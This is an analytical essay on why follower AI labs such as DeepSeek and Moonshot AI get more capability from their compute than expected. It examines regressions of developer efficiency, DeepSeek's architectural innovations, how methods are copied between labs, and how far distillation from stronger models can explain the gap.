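A national compute gap is also a poor substitute for the gap between two final training runs. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected China to be only three to six months behind despite a fivefold American lead in compute, because the compute in a single project is what counts. It estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. The two American companies would then have 5 to 15 times as much compute as DeepSeek.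 Huxiu adds that China divides its compute among more labs than the United States does, which could make the gap between individual labs larger than the national one.

The argument that American and Chinese labs use the same methods is reasonable but incomplete. AI Futures Project argues that a large gap in methods between the United States and China is hard to sustain because algorithmic secrets leak, but also thinks the United States is probably ahead if there is a gap. Chinese labs publish much of their work and adopt each other's methods. For example, DeepSeek introduced a technique in May 2024 that cut the memory its models need for earlier text by more than 93 percent, and Moonshot AI and Z.AI later adopted it. But this doesn't show how soon Chinese labs learn the methods that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps secret.

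If American methods reach Chinese labs six months late, an eightfold compute gap should produce a lag of about 11 months instead of 7.6. With CAISI's lag figure of eight months, R would be about 2.2, so part of the gap Azhar and Petrovic noticed would still be unexplained.

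## How much models trained on equal compute differ

The central estimate for a follower with a tenth of the frontier's compute and a seven-month lag was a residual of about 1.5 times. Models of the same age and training compute differ in performance, so a residual of that size may not need a special explanation. An analyst has to know how much such models ordinarily differ before drawing conclusions from a residual.

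The best measurements come from Mertens and colleagues, who collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score came from its compute, release date and developer.

### From scores to compute multipliers

The scores are from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. After correcting for lucky guesses, Mertens and colleagues convert each score y into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so that log-odds rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

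The regression from the first section groups release dates into three periods and includes a separate effect for each of ten major developers. Small developers are the baseline, with an effect of zero.

The slope is 0.789, meaning that ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would take a model from 50 to 69 percent. To restate any other effect as a compute multiplier, Mertens and colleagues divide it by the slope and raise 10 to the result:

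M = 10^(effect / slope)

Microsoft's effect is 1.407. Dividing this by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60, so Microsoft's models score as well as small developers' models trained on about 60 times as much compute.

By the same conversion, shared progress between the first and last periods amounted to a factor of 7.5. All of this progress had occurred by the middle period, which ended in June 2024.

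### Differences between labs and within them

Compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores across the 809 models. This figure comes from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Developer effects explain 14 to 34 percent, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3 to 10 percent. In the full sample, differences between individual models account for the remaining 47 percent.

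All ten major developers got more out of their compute than small developers did. DeepSeek had the lowest multiplier, 2.3, while Microsoft and Nvidia had the highest, at about 61. The other seven ranged from about 5 for Meta to 23 for the Chinese start-up 01.AI.

Models from the same developer differ almost as much. After the regression accounts for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is still 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. If the regression predicted a score of 50 percent for both, the first would score about 65 percent and the second about 35. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gap is 186-fold.

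Training data is one likely cause of these differences. *LLMs on the Line* found in experiments that the training text and tokenizer determined how loss on one kind of text related to loss on another, while model size and even large changes in architecture had little effect. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compared 92 open models and found that accounting for design choices, such as the share of code in the training data, improved predictions of test scores by 3 to 28 percent over using model size and token count alone.

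Post-training also causes models trained on equal compute to differ, especially in mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models to estimate the score that only about 2 percent of models exceed at each level of compute. Models fresh from pre-training were already close to this ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5, so MATH Level 5 scores depend much more on post-training.

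Many of the 809 entries are also variants of one another. Other people modify and re-release open-weight models, and 770 of the models that Mertens and colleagues took from a public leaderboard derive from 211 base models. The data therefore contain fewer than 809 independent attempts at training a model.

### DeepSeek's place depends on the sample

DeepSeek's multiplier of 2.3 is not statistically significant. If we treat the slope as exact, the multiplier's 95 percent range is about 0.6 to 8, so DeepSeek could have been less efficient than the average small developer or several times more efficient.

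Mertens and colleagues also repeat the regression for the major developers alone, then separately for the smaller and larger halves of those developers' models. The coefficients from different samples aren't comparable, because the baseline changes from small developers to what appears to be Nvidia. Among the larger models, DeepSeek's coefficient would make it about 160,000 times as efficient as the baseline, which is not a believable estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency.

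Comparing developers within one sample avoids this problem because the baseline cancels out. The table gives each developer's efficiency as a multiple of DeepSeek's, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Developer | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers | The larger 61 of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 01.AI | 10 | 9 | 0.6 |
| xAI | 5.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
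| OpenAI | 4.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Google | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek ranks last in the full sample. Among larger models, which matter most for the debate about followers, it is level with Google and well ahead of Meta and Alibaba, but behind OpenAI and Anthropic. These rankings give no evidence that DeepSeek was unusually efficient by the standards of leading labs.

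The ranking is uncertain. xAI comes first among larger models, but Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. The slope for larger models is only 0.467, so modest differences in score produce large multipliers. OpenAI's lead of 4.2 times over DeepSeek would be 2.3 times at the full sample's slope.

Mertens and colleagues' estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also looks too high. The standard formula gives this figure when applied to all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. If they calculated it that way, the study overstates V3's compute 18-fold and understates its efficiency by the same factor.

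The effect on DeepSeek's overall multiplier depends on how many of its models have the same error. If only one model in five, V3, were affected, correcting it would raise the multiplier from 2.3 to about 4. If all of them were affected equally, the corrected multiplier would be about 40, and DeepSeek would move from last place to third. Other labs' mixture-of-experts models may have the same error.

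### Why scale still dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, compared with 32 percent for all models. The difference comes from how much compute varies. The best model in their first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which by their figures used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. That increase alone predicts a gain of 2.9 in log-odds, more than the actual 2.5.

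OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and the study's figure of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is a guess. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a middle value of 3 × 10²⁶, the gain predicted from compute would be 2.0, which is still about 80 percent of the total.

The result is less certain when Mertens and colleagues leave out closed models with guessed compute, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the last period. V3's score is 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's in log-odds. Compute predicts 1.5 of that difference if all of V3's parameters are counted in the compute estimate, but only about 0.5 if just the active ones are.

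Scale can drive most of the frontier's progress over two years and still explain little about how a follower compares with the frontier. A follower and a frontier model released at the same time might differ tenfold in training compute, and ordinary differences between models can easily affect capability more than a gap of that size.

### Comparing a residual with the spread

The 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles gives a rough test of whether a residual is unusually large. If model effects follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the gap implies a standard deviation of a factor of 4.3. The table shows how often ordinary variation would produce a residual at least as large as the one in the first column.

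| Residual | One model | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 39% | 29% |
| 3× | 22% | 6% |
| 6× | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10× | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 20× | 2% | Under 0.1% |

A single model with a residual of 1.5 or even 3 is unremarkable. The sixfold residual from the toy example is unusual but not rare. If four models from one lab averaged a sixfold residual, the lab would almost certainly have some lasting advantage. But the last column assumes that the four models are independent, and a lab's models often share training data or a base model. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so a lucky result with V3 would have carried over to R1.

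Comparing one follower with one frontier model widens the spread, because both can be unusual for their compute. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5 scored 73 and 85 percent after the correction for guessing. V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-4.5 used 3 × 10²⁶, a 91-fold gap, which makes V3's residual about 12. Two models with equally good methods would differ by that much in the same direction about one time in nine. The study's own compute figures give a residual of 8, because its two apparent errors nearly cancel. Correcting only the V3 figure would give about 160.

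People also tend to ask about a follower because it did surprisingly well. Even if ten follower models had no special advantage, we would expect the best of them to beat its prediction by a factor of about nine. A fair test would therefore include the several models DeepSeek released before V3 and R1, which attracted much less attention.

The 41-fold spread is probably too wide to use in a careful analysis of flagship models, because it includes errors in the compute estimates and comes from a single benchmark, on which a model specialized in something else can do badly. An index such as the ECI averages out some of the variation between benchmarks. But flagship models also differ. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used several times as much compute as GPT-5 to reach similar performance.

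A follower can also be compared with the best models of its size instead of the average one. Zhang and colleagues estimated performance ceilings from models released up to March 2025, and these mostly held for open-weight models released over the following year, so a model well above its ceiling would be hard to explain as ordinary variation. The exception was MATH Level 5, where the ceiling kept rising, so a follower that beats the previous year's ceiling in mathematics may just be newer.

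None of these thresholds can be applied to current followers without caution, because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models. Their data don't include the compute such models use while answering, so the models would have looked more efficient than they are. Adding the ten excluded models, including o1, made frontier progress look less dependent on scale but didn't change how much of the variation each factor explained.

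Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. While such a method is still spreading, a lab that has it will look roughly ten times as efficient as one that doesn't. R1 came out during such a period, only months after o1, so the right comparison was with the few other early reasoning models.

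### Teachers count as developer efficiency

A developer's lasting advantage is not necessarily due to skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models, but Mertens and colleagues keep them in their data, so their developer effect also includes whatever student models gained from their teachers.

The two developers with the largest effects both made heavy use of teacher models. Microsoft's best-known small models are the Phi series. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that about 21 billion of the 27 billion tokens in phi-1.5's training data were synthetic. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) states that the Phi models before phi-4 largely distilled GPT-4. Microsoft's totals don't include the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, so some of the 60-fold multiplier comes from OpenAI's compute.

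It is hard to tell how much of phi-4's capability came from its teacher, GPT-4. Abdin and colleagues report that phi-4 beat GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions, and they take this as evidence that their data and post-training did more than copy the teacher.

The study's example of progress in small models is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which matched a 2023 Google model with a fiftieth of the compute. Nvidia made it by cutting down one of its own larger models and training what was left to imitate the original. The study's compute figure implies only about 100 billion training tokens, so it evidently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

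A developer's use of teacher models can also change. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without distilling from other companies' models, so a developer effect estimated when Microsoft was releasing its Phi models is a poor guide to it. Separating skill from distillation in a regression like this one would require knowing which models had teachers, which labs often don't disclose.

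## How much efficiency gains can explain

A follower lab can become more efficient through methods it invents, methods it copies from other labs, or methods the whole field shares. Only an advantage that frontier labs lack can offset a compute gap. Frontier labs have private methods too, so the follower's net advantage is the efficiency multiplier from its private methods divided by the multiplier from theirs. If a follower's private methods make it twice as efficient and a frontier lab's make it three times as efficient, the follower is two-thirds as efficient as the frontier lab.

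Copying can at most bring a follower level with the lab it copied. It still affects the residual, because expected capability depends on how late the follower's methods are. In the earlier calculation for a tenfold compute gap, a six-month lag in methods raised the residual from 1.5 to 3.6.

A follower would need a large lead in methods to match the frontier's best model on a tenth of the compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, the lead would have to be about 15 months, and if they improve threefold, about 25 months. But followers trail the frontier, so they have less to make up. At the sixfold rate, a lead of less than three months would explain a residual of 1.5.

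### What DeepSeek's innovations save

DeepSeek is the usual example of a follower with better methods. Some of its innovations reduce the operations needed for training. Others save memory, time or running costs, and these hardly affect a residual calculated from FLOP.

The mixture-of-experts design saves training compute by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would need if it used all of them. The efficiency gain is much smaller than 18×, because using all the parameters would also produce a better model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate of about 2×, taken from earlier studies of the design.

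Mixture-of-experts models train badly if they keep sending tokens to the same few experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score when selecting which experts process a token. After every training step, it lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises the bonus of underused ones.

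Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory when the model is running. To write a new token, a language model uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for all the earlier tokens. DeepSeek compresses most of this information into one short vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This cut the memory needed for earlier text by more than 93 percent. It does little to reduce the compute needed for pre-training, but more efficient generation helps a lab whose models write a lot of text during reinforcement learning.

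Training with 8-bit numbers saves time and memory, though Interconnects puts the gain below 2× because labs convert only part of the calculation. It doesn't change the number of operations a run needs, so it helps a lab with few chips complete a larger run but doesn't explain why 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP produced such a good model. The same is true of the software DeepSeek wrote to keep its chips computing while they exchange data over the H800's slow connections.

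GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, reduces the compute and memory needed for reinforcement learning. Older methods often train a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt will score, and then reward attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO instead compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so the lab doesn't have to train a critic or keep it in memory. This saved very little compute in V3 because its post-training stage was short, but it matters more for reasoning models.

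### Whether DeepSeek-V3 was on trend

After R1's release, Epoch AI argued that V3's efficiency was impressive but not very unusual. V3 had matched or beaten Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute. The compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance had been falling about threefold a year, and faster if post-training was included. Epoch AI saw V3 as part of this trend.

The release dates weaken that argument. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, only five months before V3. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it should rise by a factor of 1.6 in five months, and if it improves sixfold a year, by a factor of 2.1. V3's tenfold gain over Llama is about five or six times what those rates predict. A tenfold gain fits a threefold yearly trend only if the comparison model is about two years older than V3 or was inefficient for its date.

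Llama 3.1 405B probably was inefficient, since Meta didn't use a mixture-of-experts design, which would have made it roughly twice as efficient. Accounting for this leaves a factor of about 3 unexplained at the threefold rate of efficiency gains. Amodei's comparison of V3 with American models from about a year earlier left nothing unexplained, but it relied on his guess about falling costs. V3 was clearly more efficient than Meta's model, but this doesn't establish that it was more efficient than the best closed models of the time.

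DeepSeek also published its methods. Epoch AI expects multi-head latent attention, the new load balancing and the shared experts to improve performance even in the largest training runs, so frontier labs had good reason to adopt any of these they lacked. Any advantage these methods gave DeepSeek would have shrunk once other labs trained new models.

### Gains in 2026 models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, released a year earlier, and credits the combined changes to the architecture, training recipe and data. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes two of the architectural changes. Kimi Delta Attention reduces the computation and memory needed for long inputs, and Attention Residuals let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on instead of adding them all equally. K3 also uses a smaller share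 of its experts, effectively 16 out of 896.

A gain of 2.5 in a year is near the bottom of the range of 2 to 6 cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By its own account, Moonshot AI improved its methods no faster than the field did. The company didn't explain in its announcement how it measured the gain, and the figure may leave out improvements in post-training.

DeepSeek's best-documented efficiency gains in V4 are in inference. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation V3.2 needs to generate each new token and 10 percent of the memory to store earlier text. The evidence on training efficiency is less direct. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the pre-trained version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most benchmarks in the company's own tests. By the estimates given earlier, V4-Flash took about 30 percent less compute to pre-train than V3.2.

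*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports a larger gain. DeepSeek says the pre-trained model is comparable to V4-Pro's pre-trained model in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. The saving in training compute is smaller because DeepSeek used more data. The model uses 16 billion parameters to generate text and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which implies 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. V4-Pro needed 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gain is about 2.2-fold. DeepSeek ran these comparisons itself, but a gain of that size within months is faster than Moonshot AI's.

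DeepSeek partly credits better training data. It also says that V4.1-Flash's post-training used no new algorithms, and that all the important changes were in how the company generated tasks, training examples and practice environments.

An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also suggests that data matters more than architecture. It combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/300,000 of V3's training compute, and the article warns that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

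If data is also the main source of gains in large models, studying a follower's architecture won't explain most of its efficiency. Because labs rarely release their training data, an outsider has trouble distinguishing a lab that selected its data well from one that filled its dataset with a stronger model's answers.

### Gains that grow with compute

Epoch AI gives another reason to doubt that progress came from a steady stream of new algorithms. A few changes that help more at larger scales may account for much of it. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without various innovations. They compared the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

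The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer was 352-fold.

The other large gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law had led labs to put most of their additional compute into larger models, and the Chinchilla law shifted the balance toward more data. At 2023 budgets, this shift was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much compute.

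Together, these two innovations account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain that the paper reconstructs. The many smaller improvements to optimizers, activation functions and other components add little. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. Small labs may also have trouble finding the methods that help most at large scale, because these can show little benefit in small experiments.

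Followers and frontier labs already use Transformers, so a scaling law fitted to current models includes the steeper improvement. That improvement therefore doesn't imply that DeepSeek or Moonshot AI gets less out of the Transformer than its scaling law predicts. The efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year as training budgets rise, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2×. The ordinary Transformer is the better baseline for comparing today's labs.

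Scale would still favor the frontier if newer methods also work better in large runs. The study stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Its largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so it extrapolates a long way, and small errors in the measured slopes could change the result a lot. It also didn't test different datasets, so it can't show how much improvements in data contributed.

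### The 60-fold catch-up estimate

Other evidence suggests that followers benefit from very fast progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 3× to 60× a year. The 60× figure is MIRI's estimate for catching up with a capability that some model already has.

For each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI takes the first model to reach that level and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the required compute fell. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average across levels was 57× a year and the median was 16×. After considering other research, the analyst estimated 20× a year overall, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 200×.

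A critic objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with less compute even if the field had made little progress. When the analyst reran the calculation without them, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then accepted that the objection was wrong.

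The critic's broader doubts about the method are harder to dismiss. The estimated yearly rates of efficiency gain for individual capability levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference that a week of progress in methods can't explain. Many closed models have no compute estimate, so an inefficient model can count as the first to reach a level when an efficient one got there earlier. Later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and many use extra compute to reason when they answer, which the estimate leaves out.

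Even the median efficiency gain, 16× a year, could account for an average follower's capability. A follower seven months behind a frontier with ten times its compute has matched an older frontier model using about a quarter of that model's compute. A fourfold saving in seven months is equivalent to about 11× a year, which is below the median.

The 16× and 60× figures measure how quickly labs catch up, but not how much of that speed comes from better methods. MIRI deliberately includes distilled models, because labs that are catching up can use existing models to train new ones. If distillation is common, it raises the measured rate.

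Whether followers catch up quickly also seems to depend on the skill. The performance ceilings that Zhang and colleagues estimated mostly held for newer models, except in mathematics. If the compute needed for every skill were falling 16-fold a year, many more models should have exceeded the other ceilings, at least where scores still had room to rise.

### Copying ideas

Labs can copy a method without access to the model that uses it. For example, other labs released reasoning models within months of o1, some of which took several times less training compute. Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, the idea spread at least as fast between frontier labs as to followers.

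RoseTTAFold, the academic team's imitation of AlphaFold 2, shows that a capable group may need little information to imitate a model. The team knew some broad features of Google DeepMind's design but lacked the exact architecture and the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's paper. RoseTTAFold averaged 80 percent on a standard measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90 percent.

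RoseTTAFold is poor evidence about efficiency because it is uncertain whether it took more or less compute to train than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, from four weeks of training on 64 V100 chips. That implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations per second for each chip. Epoch AI used 125 trillion for the same chip in its ImageGPT example, which would raise RoseTTAFold's total to 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice AlphaFold 2's. The right figure depends on whether the RoseTTAFold team used the chip's fastest mode.

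Followers also copy one another, which saves them a lot of duplicate research. *Kimi K2* describes a model that combines DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention with Muon, a training algorithm that helps a model learn more from each token. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI then replaced 24 of K3's attention layers with DeepSeek's newer sparse attention.

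Frontier labs' unpublished methods are harder to copy than published ones. Mertens and colleagues think the large efficiency differences between developers mean methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. But their estimates of these differences include help from teacher models, so the estimates don't measure the effect of private methods alone.

### Whether followers have an advantage

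Epoch AI doubts that invention and copying can make up for a tenfold compute gap. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, so labs with more compute can test more ideas. They can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from labs with plenty of compute.

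Copying also helps both frontier labs and followers. Researchers move between them in both directions, and followers that release open models make their methods easy to study. Epoch AI cites economic research in which a 10 percent rise in R&D by companies with similar technology increased a company's own market value by 2 to 3 percent. Market value isn't training efficiency, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that copying could produce a tenfold gain in training efficiency.

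These are good reasons to think that a follower can't overtake the frontier through efficiency alone. They are weaker reasons to doubt that efficiency explains the residual, because followers are still months behind. Timely copying and a modest invention of the follower's own would be enough to explain a residual of 1.5, though one of six or ten would be much harder to explain this way.

The best argument that followers could be more inventive is that they have to be. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", which forced it to concentrate on basic research and efficiency. Epoch AI adds that a failed training run costs a frontier lab much more than it costs a follower, so the frontier lab may prefer proven recipes while the follower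 tries riskier ones.

This is plausible, but companies like to credit their own ingenuity, and frontier labs want efficiency too. Moonshot AI's reported efficiency gain from K2 to K3 was no faster than the field's. Necessity may have improved Chinese labs' ability to save memory and work around slow chip connections more than their ability to get more capability from each operation.

Followers have a clearer advantage in research costs, because they can skip many experiments that failed elsewhere. Other labs learned from o1's success that reasoning models were worth the investment. In early 2025, Interconnects predicted that many teams would replicate what OpenAI had built, at a tenth of the cost.

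A follower that already knows which method works mainly saves research compute, because it needs fewer experiments to reproduce the method. Its final run still needs about as many operations as any other lab's run with the same method, data and target capability. Skipping failed experiments can therefore explain how Z.AI keeps up on a twenty-third of OpenAI's research compute, but not why a follower's final run would produce a better model than predicted from its FLOP and methods.

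## How much distillation can explain

Distillation, unlike skipping failed experiments, can make the final model better than its own training compute would predict, because another lab paid for the teacher's compute. The size of the effect depends mainly on what the student still lacks and how much of the teacher's output the follower can obtain.

### Why a teacher's answers save compute

In reinforcement learning, a model finds good solutions by trial and error. Suppose it solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Generating the million tokens takes 2 million FLOP per active parameter, while training on the one correct solution takes only 60,000. A lab that gets the solution from a teacher uses only the training compute, about a thirty-fourth of the total. If the model never solves the problem, trial and error gives it almost nothing to learn from,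 but it can still learn from a teacher's solution.

The real saving is smaller because the model also learns from failed attempts, though only a little from each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning provides little information per attempt because it usually gives each one a single score, however long it is, whereas a teacher can give the student feedback on every token.

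Labs also use teacher models to process and refine existing data, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that most distillation is of this kind. Labs buy this work through an API, a service that lets developers send requests to a model and pay by the token. A lab that has money but can't get enough chips can obtain more compute this way. Anthropic says that labs also had Claude produce tens of thousands of tasks for their own models to practise on.

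### Fixed answers and on-policy distillation

The simplest method is to collect a teacher's answers and train the student to reproduce them. This is called off-policy distillation because the student learns from text it didn't write. Its weakness is that the student trains only on the teacher's steps, so the training data may not include examples of how to recover from the student's own mistakes.

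In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own attempt, and the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each step. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, so the student gets detailed feedback on its own mistakes.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on fixed teacher answers, and used only mathematics and coding problems. The scores are percentages.

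| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. It also seems to have taught the model to solve new problems. Given 64 tries at each AIME 2024 problem, the model solved 90 percent of them at least once both before and after reinforcement learning, and 93 percent after on-policy distillation.

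The tenfold saving applies to only one stage of training and leaves out the compute Alibaba used to train the teacher. If the 8-billion-parameter model saw all 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for Qwen3, its pre-training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On H100-class chips at 30 percent utilization, the 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning come to about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. Replacing reinforcement learning with distillation therefore saved about 1 percent of the model's total compute.

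The gain in scores matters more for a residual. To convert it into a compute multiplier, we would need to know how much extra pre-training would have produced the same scores, which Alibaba's comparison doesn't measure.

Running the teacher adds little compute when the teacher isn't much larger than the student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combined distillation with reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The student soon picked up the teacher's more concise reasoning, so each training step took less time than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning.

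A follower can't do on-policy distillation in this form with a closed American model because, according to Interconnects, commercial APIs don't provide the necessary probabilities. It can ask the closed model to grade whole attempts, but then it again gets only one score per attempt. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Interconnects considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek did this during a live reinforcement learning run, because the requests were spread over so many accounts.

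The full method works with an open-weight teacher or one of the lab's own models. DeepSeek used it for V4, with its own specialist models as teachers. A tenfold saving like Alibaba's is therefore poor evidence of what a lab could gain by distilling Claude, which is neither open-weight nor the lab's own.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

The most systematic evidence comes from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities during pre-training. The results fit a law that resembles the Chinchilla law:

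student loss = teacher loss + m × (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵞ

N is now the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor m reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher improves. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The law predicted losses to within about 1 percent.

Because m grows, a better teacher can eventually produce a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. A strong teacher makes predictions that a weak student can't reproduce, so the student learns less from imitating them.

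Distillation beats ordinary training only under two conditions. First, the student's compute must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size, because ordinary training always catches up given enough data and compute. Second, the teacher must already exist or have uses beyond training this one student. Otherwise, it is better to train the student directly than to train a teacher first.

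Running a large teacher can also take a lot of compute. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, running it more than quadruples the compute per training token, from 6 to 26 FLOP per student parameter.

A follower that distils from a rival avoids most of the compute needed to train and run a teacher, because the teacher already exists and the rival runs it. The analyst also leaves the teacher's compute out of the residual. This is close to the best case that Busbridge and colleagues consider, in which the teacher adds no compute.

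But we can't use their law to estimate how much DeepSeek or Moonshot AI gained from distillation. They measured loss on English web text, while followers want better test scores. Their student models trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which closed models don't provide. They also studied distillation during pre-training, while followers mostly use a rival's answers later, after their model has trained on trillions of tokens of other text.

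### Savings in real models

Some of the best evidence on larger models comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Those models had no comparable reasoning training beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that the training set contains about 4 billion tokens, based on 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on this data once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a five-thousandth of R1's training compute.

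| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that the students needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their GPQA-Diamond scores, and orders of magnitude less to reach their MATH scores. The difference probably arises because doing well on MATH mainly takes careful working, which a small model can learn from examples, while GPQA-Diamond also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. On AIME and GPQA-Diamond, the smallest student scored less than half as much as R1.

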